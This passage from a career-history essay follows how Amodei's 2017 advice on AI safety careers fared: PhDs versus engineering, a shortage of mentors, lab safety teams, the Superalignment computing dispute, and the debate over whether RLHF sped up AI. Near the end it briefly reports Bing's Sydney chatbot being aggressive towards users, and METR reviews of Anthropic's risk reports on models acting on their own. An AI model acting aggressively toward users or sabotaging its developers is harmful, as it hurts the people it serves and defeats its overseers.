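Olsson had also left a PhD, but it took her three years. She was studying computational neuroscience at New York University and found the work solitary and slow. The lab and the project both seemed good, so for a long time she couldn't work out why she was unhappy. Eventually she decided she could leave without knowing. She expected to end up in data science at a company she didn't care about. Instead she wrote to Greg Brockman of OpenAI, whom she knew slightly from MIT and who turned out to be hiring software engineers. She then moved to Google Brain and later, as the *AI safety researcher career review* records, to Anthropic.

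She compared a PhD to a hackerspace, a shared workshop full of equipment. People who arrive with a project can make good use of it, even if they later abandon the project, but people who start plugging things together without one produce nothing. She recommended doing something else between an undergraduate degree and a PhD, because undergraduates are used to being set tasks and suddenly have to set their own. Amodei had told students which subject to choose and where to study it, but he said much less about whether they would like it there.

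Her main complaint was about Ziegler's goal. When he said that he had wanted to work on AI safety "in the abstract", she replied that AI safety was a community of people who like to use the phrase, not a single field. One group was training RL agents on human preferences, MIRI was proving theorems about decision theory, and her own team studied how tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. These jobs need very different skills, so she thought people should decide which problem they think will matter, based on how they expect AI to develop, before choosing what to learn.

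Ziegler said he had picked OpenAI's safety team because its approach looked the most promising. He expected companies and governments to have strong incentives to use AI systems whose reasoning people could not easily oversee, and he wanted someone to know how to give such systems the right goals. He added that an engineer can borrow much of this thinking, since he had to judge which team had the best plan rather than invent one.

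Amodei had partly anticipated Olsson's objection. He told Wiblin that his advice covered the kind of safety work he was excited about, and that MIRI's work would need a different background. But Olsson thought the right preparation varied even within ML. Researchers on image-fooling attacks already agreed on their questions and methods, so a competent engineer could contribute straight away. Other problems had no agreed method and needed someone who could work out how to approach them.

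Some safety work didn't need ML knowledge. By November 2018 OpenAI's safety team had grown to about six people and was advertising for a software engineer, with no ML experience required. The job included building a website to collect human feedback and making experiments run faster. In July 2017, Amodei had named very strong ML talent as what the field lacked.

### Who needs a PhD

In later guides, whether to get a PhD mostly depended on the job the reader wanted. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (Rogers-Smith, 2022) treats a PhD as the default for people who want to choose and lead research projects, and as unnecessary for those who want to carry them out. DeepMind required a PhD for its research scientists but not for its research engineers, while the distinction between the two jobs was disappearing at OpenAI and Anthropic.

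The safety researcher Rohin Shah, in a passage Rogers-Smith adapted, could name ten people without PhDs who were leading research and clearly deserved funding. But he thought several of them might have been doing much better work five years later if they had done a PhD.

Rogers-Smith collected some rough signs that a person was ready:

| Goal | Sign of readiness in 2022 |
|---|---|
| A top-20 ML PhD programme | A first-author workshop paper, plus a conference paper as roughly third author |
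| An interview for research engineer at DeepMind | Able to reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours |
| An engineering job at Anthropic, starting at once | Able to add a feature to a major ML library, or fix a serious bug in one, in a few weeks |

Students now needed a fair amount of research experience to get into a PhD program, even if they wanted the PhD to learn research. Rogers-Smith suggested that some spend a year or more after university as research assistants to build up the publications they needed. With a five-year PhD on top, that route is much longer than the one Amodei sketched. The engineering tests in the table are more outdated, because AI systems can now do much of the work they require.

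People also disagreed about whether there was time for a PhD. Rogers-Smith thought a PhD looked like a poor choice if AGI was five years away, and that the delay mattered less if it was 15. In the career review *AI safety technical research*, 80,000 Hours' advisers think it plausible that transformative AI will arrive by the end of the 2030s, but they expect a person's fit for a particular PhD to matter more than the delay. A student with a good supervisor can do useful safety work during the PhD, and can drop out if AI moves faster than expected.

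That is a good answer for a student whose thesis is about safety, but a weaker one for someone who plans to spend five years on an unrelated topic as training, which is roughly what Leike recommended. A student who started an American PhD in the autumn after Amodei's interview would have finished around 2022 or 2023, about when ChatGPT made ML researchers even more sought after. One who starts in 2027 will finish in 2032 or 2033. AI already does so much of the labs' coding that it is hard to guess what the labs will want from a new researcher by then.

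### How far Amodei's advice travelled

Leike's interview most clearly follows from Amodei's 2017 interview. Wiblin presented it as a follow-up and told people to listen to Amodei's first. When he introduced Ziegler and Olsson, Wiblin also mentioned Amodei's episode as one of three that explained the subject to newcomers.

Olsson's 80,000 Hours guide credits the advice that Amodei gave directly to Ziegler, an applicant, and does not cite the interview. Four years later, Rogers-Smith recommended Olsson's guide and Rahtz's account of his eight-month replication, also without citing the interview. Mukobi (2022), in *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering*, recommends the same two sources. So some of what Amodei told Ziegler probably reached people who had never heard the podcast.

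Similar advice can have other origins, though. The sixth of the seven levels in Mukobi's guide is to reimplement at least five papers. Mukobi included this step after talking to researchers and engineers at most of the organisations doing safety experiments, who all called it good training and a sign of a strong candidate. They may have noticed the same thing as Amodei independently.

80,000 Hours now seems to prefer the later material. The selected highlights on its archive page for technical safety careers include Leike's interview, the interview with Ziegler and Olsson, and Olsson's guide, but not Amodei's episode. This is sensible for readers who want instructions, since Amodei spent half of his interview on other topics.

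### From scarce talent to scarce managers

By 2022 Amodei's company, Anthropic, was describing the shortage differently. Rogers-Smith quotes it as saying that the hard part is a long history of writing code, and that "ML is the easy bit, we can teach that". That February, 80,000 Hours added a note to Olsson's guide to say that safety teams seemed to need software engineers even more than in 2018, and that applicants needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied.

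Other employers still put ML first. A commenter on Mukobi's guide was happy to hire engineers with good ML skills who were rusty on safety, because they could pick up the safety knowledge on the job much more easily than the coding or the ML. But *How to be an AI safety research engineer* warns that hiring managers have no use for a good engineer who doesn't care about any of the issues. So applicants have to care about safety, but they can learn most of the details later. Amodei said much the same in 2017, except that he thought caring about safety was common.

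The bigger change is that skilled people can now struggle to enter the field. In its career review, 80,000 Hours still describes a strong need for researchers and engineers, but it attributes the difficulty of getting a job to a shortage of managers. It estimated that only about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI in 2022, and they had to supervise newcomers as well as do the research. Rogers-Smith also found that the field had too few mentors.

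If managers are the bottleneck, another well-trained beginner adds less than Amodei's account suggests, and an experienced researcher who is willing to supervise adds more. A shortage of managers would also affect how a beginner should compare the routes. Rogers-Smith advised people to spend their first few years wherever they would improve fastest, and thought that the vast majority of good mentors were outside the safety field. The career review advises readers to compare a prospective PhD supervisor with the manager they would have in industry, and to ask the supervisor's current and former students frank questions.

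Several programmes now serve the purpose for which Amodei recommended the Brain Residency. The review lists a six-month residency at OpenAI and student internships at Google DeepMind. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs each participant with an established safety researcher, and most of its mentors do experimental work. Beginners can therefore get supervised practice in safety research without first spending years on a PhD. That option was not really available when Leike warned people against working alone.

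Rogers-Smith also worried about the opposite mistake. Some people spend a couple of years building skills in ordinary ML jobs and never switch to safety, because they can easily persuade themselves that their current work is helping. Leike's advice to build skills first carries this risk, as does any route that starts outside a safety team.

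## Working on the safety team of a leading AI lab

Amodei generally advised people who already had the skills to work at a large industrial lab instead of a university. He counted OpenAI as an industrial lab even though it was a nonprofit. He admitted to Wiblin that he was "a bit biased", and he was recruiting for his two-person safety team, but he also encouraged listeners to apply to DeepMind.

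He gave four reasons:

- Labs had more computing power, and partly because of this they were winning the competition for talent.
- His kind of safety research had to keep up with the newest ML, and he thought labs had done most of the groundbreaking work of the previous couple of years.
- People at the forefront of AI would find it easier to build safety into the final system. He described this as OpenAI's general view.
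- Friendships between people at different labs would make a reckless race less likely.

Amodei expected many people to disagree about universities. He praised several academic groups, including Pieter Abbeel's at Berkeley and Percy Liang's at Stanford, and noted that some professors split their time between a university and a lab.

### Computing power and who gets it

Labs still have the advantage in resources. According to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), safety researchers inside a lab may have stronger models, more computing power and more information than they would outside. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* also lists colleagues as a benefit, since labs are among the few places where many people think carefully about how to make AI go well.

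But a lab's computing power helps safety researchers only if its managers give them a share, and OpenAI's record on this is poor. Its safety team also kept losing its leaders. Christiano (2023) recounts in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that Geoffrey Irving joined in mid-2017 and started a larger team the next year to train language models on human feedback. Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over. Christiano left in early 2021 to return to theory, and Leike, who had moved from DeepMind, replaced him.

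In 2023 OpenAI put Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in charge of a new team called Superalignment, which was meant to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20 percent of its computing power. According to 80,000 Hours, several senior members left in spring 2024 citing a lack of support, and the team had reportedly not received the promised share. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

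Leike resigned that May. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that the company had put products ahead of safety. He joined Anthropic later that month.

Leike would almost certainly have had even less computing power at a university. But a researcher who joins a lab for its resources depends on executives to keep sharing them, and OpenAI's executives apparently broke a public promise within a year.

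Good work also comes from outside the labs. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped pioneer AI control, which seeks ways to use AI systems safely even if they cannot be trusted. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, thought the value of being inside a lab depended on the project. People can still learn a lot about how neural networks work inside from openly available models, because nobody fully understands those either. But new kinds of bad behaviour can appear suddenly in a new generation of models, and researchers inside a lab can study them first.

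### From safety research to finished systems

RLHF is the best evidence for Amodei's claim that a lab's researchers can get safety methods into the final system. Christiano recounts that the OpenAI team refined the method on language models until it seemed ready for real products, and that some members then began applying it to those products. About five years after the simulated robot learned its backflip, OpenAI used the same basic method to train ChatGPT. A university group could have invented RLHF, but would have had to persuade a company to adopt it.

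Safety staff now also assess how dangerous their employer's models are. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own. One of the two internal reviewers was Daniel Ziegler, who had spent six weeks preparing for his interview at OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report externally.

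METR was less reassuring about the follow-up report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are right, the risk will grow as the models improve, unless safety staff improve the safeguards at least as quickly.

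Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. In mid-October Anthropic announced a different arrangement for other METR staff. According to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), six of them received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

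This gives a few people much of what they would get by joining Anthropic, without making them employees. But for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, while Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR still disagreed publicly with the company in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which accepts that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

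### Friends at rival labs

In 2017 Amodei could point to cooperation between OpenAI and DeepMind. The human preferences paper had three authors from each. He had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while, and told Wiblin that people who know each other can work out a disagreement without fear or uncertainty. He hoped this would still work with many more organisations involved, but he didn't think it would be easy.

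Amodei had said he wanted to stay at OpenAI and do research until somebody built AGI, but he and six other OpenAI staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021. 80,000 Hours connects the split to differing views on safety. Chris Olah and Jack Clark also left. Amodei was still working on safety at a large lab, but another company was now competing to build the strongest models.

Relations between the companies are no longer friendly. Labenz recalled an AI event in India where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Amodei would not join hands while everyone else on stage did. Anthropic's redactions are better evidence than this incident, which proves little by itself. The company told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Competition now limits what the public, and presumably other labs' safety teams, can learn about the risks.

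Rivals can still copy each other's good ideas. In 2023 Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy, which commits it to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. OpenAI and DeepMind produced similar frameworks within about a year. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced them, but also warns that all these companies face the same huge commercial pressure. OpenAI relied on donations when Amodei gave his interview. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, had filed to sell shares to the public by late October 2026.

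### Did RLHF speed up AI?

Amodei told Wiblin that he was not trying to slow down AI progress. If anything, his work might accelerate it a little, but he thought that was "probably a minor effect".

The main criticism of safety jobs at labs is that they may speed up AI development a lot. AI systems that do what people want are more useful, so they sell better and attract investment, and the labs use the money to build more powerful systems. That leaves less time to solve the remaining safety problems. RLHF is the obvious test case, since a safety team developed it and companies made money from it.

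Christiano defended the work in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Amodei, his manager on the original project, had persuaded him to use feedback from real people instead of simulating it. Christiano argued that researchers need to implement basic solutions before they can make much progress on harder problems. Before 2017, most of the ML researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong with it.

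He also thought that RLHF had made little commercial difference so far. Companies could get similar results by training models to imitate good answers, and they would have developed RLHF themselves once it mattered to them. Holding it back could lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then invest more suddenly, leaving less time to study models that are nearly dangerous. Christiano expected most of the useful safety work to happen in that period.

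He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, and had perhaps made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed strongly in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much to advance AI as an extra $10 billion of investment, and credited RLHF with at least half of that effect. He doubted that others would have developed RLHF just as soon. Apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people, no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system.

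Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought a version trained only on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

The evidence was thin. Christiano had seen comparisons between an OpenAI model trained with RLHF and one trained without it, and thought the difference was real but modest. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which was often aggressive towards users. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, and Habryka considered the result commercially useless. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just done a bad job, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

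Christiano eventually estimated that ChatGPT would make AGI arrive one to four weeks sooner, while Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks. If RLHF accounts for between half and all of that effect, Habryka's range implies that it brought AGI forward by one to four months. Habryka was even more worried that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race, since he considered them less careful than the labs already in it.

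Another objection was that if RLHF was inevitable, the safety researchers achieved nothing by developing it, and if it wasn't, they did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that most of science consists of making things happen sooner or in a better way. Any harm from RLHF also has to be weighed against its benefits. This seems right, but someone who takes credit for making a safety method available sooner also has to accept the blame for making the products that use it available sooner.

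All of these numbers are guesses, and nobody can know what would have happened since 2017 without RLHF. "Minor" is a fair description of a few days but a doubtful one of four months. Christiano thought a better argument against safety-minded people at labs was that they had helped train large language models in the first place. That applies to Amodei more than to most people, since he helped lead OpenAI's work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of ChatGPT. He may have been right about the effect of the preferences paper and still have sped up AI a great deal in the years that followed.

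The same worry applies to other safety work. A test for dangerous abilities can give developers a score to improve, and a better understanding of how a network works can help them make it more efficient.

### Whether to recommend the job

80,000 Hours has become more cautious about these jobs. In June 2023, it wrote that "many roles" at leading labs had high potential for reducing the risks from AI. The current version has "some roles", and its overall recommendation is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) explained that events over the previous year had made them more concerned about working for these companies.

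80,000 Hours still considers some safety and security jobs at labs to be among the most valuable anywhere. But it thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies, including those in marketing and operations, probably accelerate AI. It advises readers to avoid such jobs unless they have great confidence in the company's leaders. It also rejects the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, because the company presumably hired the person it thought would do the job best. If the work is harmful, that person will probably do more harm than the runner-up.

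Some companies have suggested that applicants for safety jobs try out for other roles, so even these applicants can end up doing something else. Leaving can also be difficult, because pay is high and often structured to reward staying. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it.

In July 2024 Raymond Arnold argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that 80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from its job board. Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer, and defended keeping some of OpenAI's safety jobs. His reply is consistent with the written advice, although a job-seeker could easily take a vacancy on a charity's website as a recommendation.

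80,000 Hours discloses a conflict of interest involving its largest funder. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder and argued alongside Amodei in the 2013 debate with MIRI, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister.

Todd thinks people disagree about lab jobs mostly because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. People who expect one, and think alignment research has little hope of preventing it, want an indefinite pause and believe the labs are making things worse. Others think nobody can stop AI but it will probably go well, and they are much keener on improving the odds from inside the labs. Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction about Anthropic. He considers its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate, and thinks the company looks great to people who believe its approach can solve the problems.

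Todd sees some merit in joining even a company that seems reckless. If hardly anyone there works on safety, the first few people who do may find easy improvements that nobody has made, and they can raise the alarm if something gets out of hand. But he thinks most people can't keep this up. They come to resemble their colleagues, or they quit after a couple of years, as nearly everyone who was especially worried about safety has done at OpenAI. He also distrusts the conclusion that the most useful job in the world is at a famous company that pays extremely well, because it is so convenient. He suggests having friends who will challenge you, and writing down in advance which events would make you reconsider the job.

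Wiblin and Harris include a 2018 exchange between Ziegler and Olsson about whether someone who does capabilities research at a lab can help just by caring about safety. Ziegler thought so, because colleagues who care can win the safety team more respect, but he believed that working on safety directly was significantly more valuable. Olsson replied that belonging to an organisation and caring about something in the abstract "is not an impact plan". Olsson's advice to someone who wants a company to make safer decisions was to learn how organisations make good and bad ones, then get into a position to make the decisions.

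The Superalignment team's experience suggests that even this may not be enough. Leike had expertise, a senior position and his employer's public promise of computing power, but his team still struggled to get it. Anyone with an offer from a safety team could ask how much of the promised computing power the team received last year, and whether anyone on it has ever got a release delayed.
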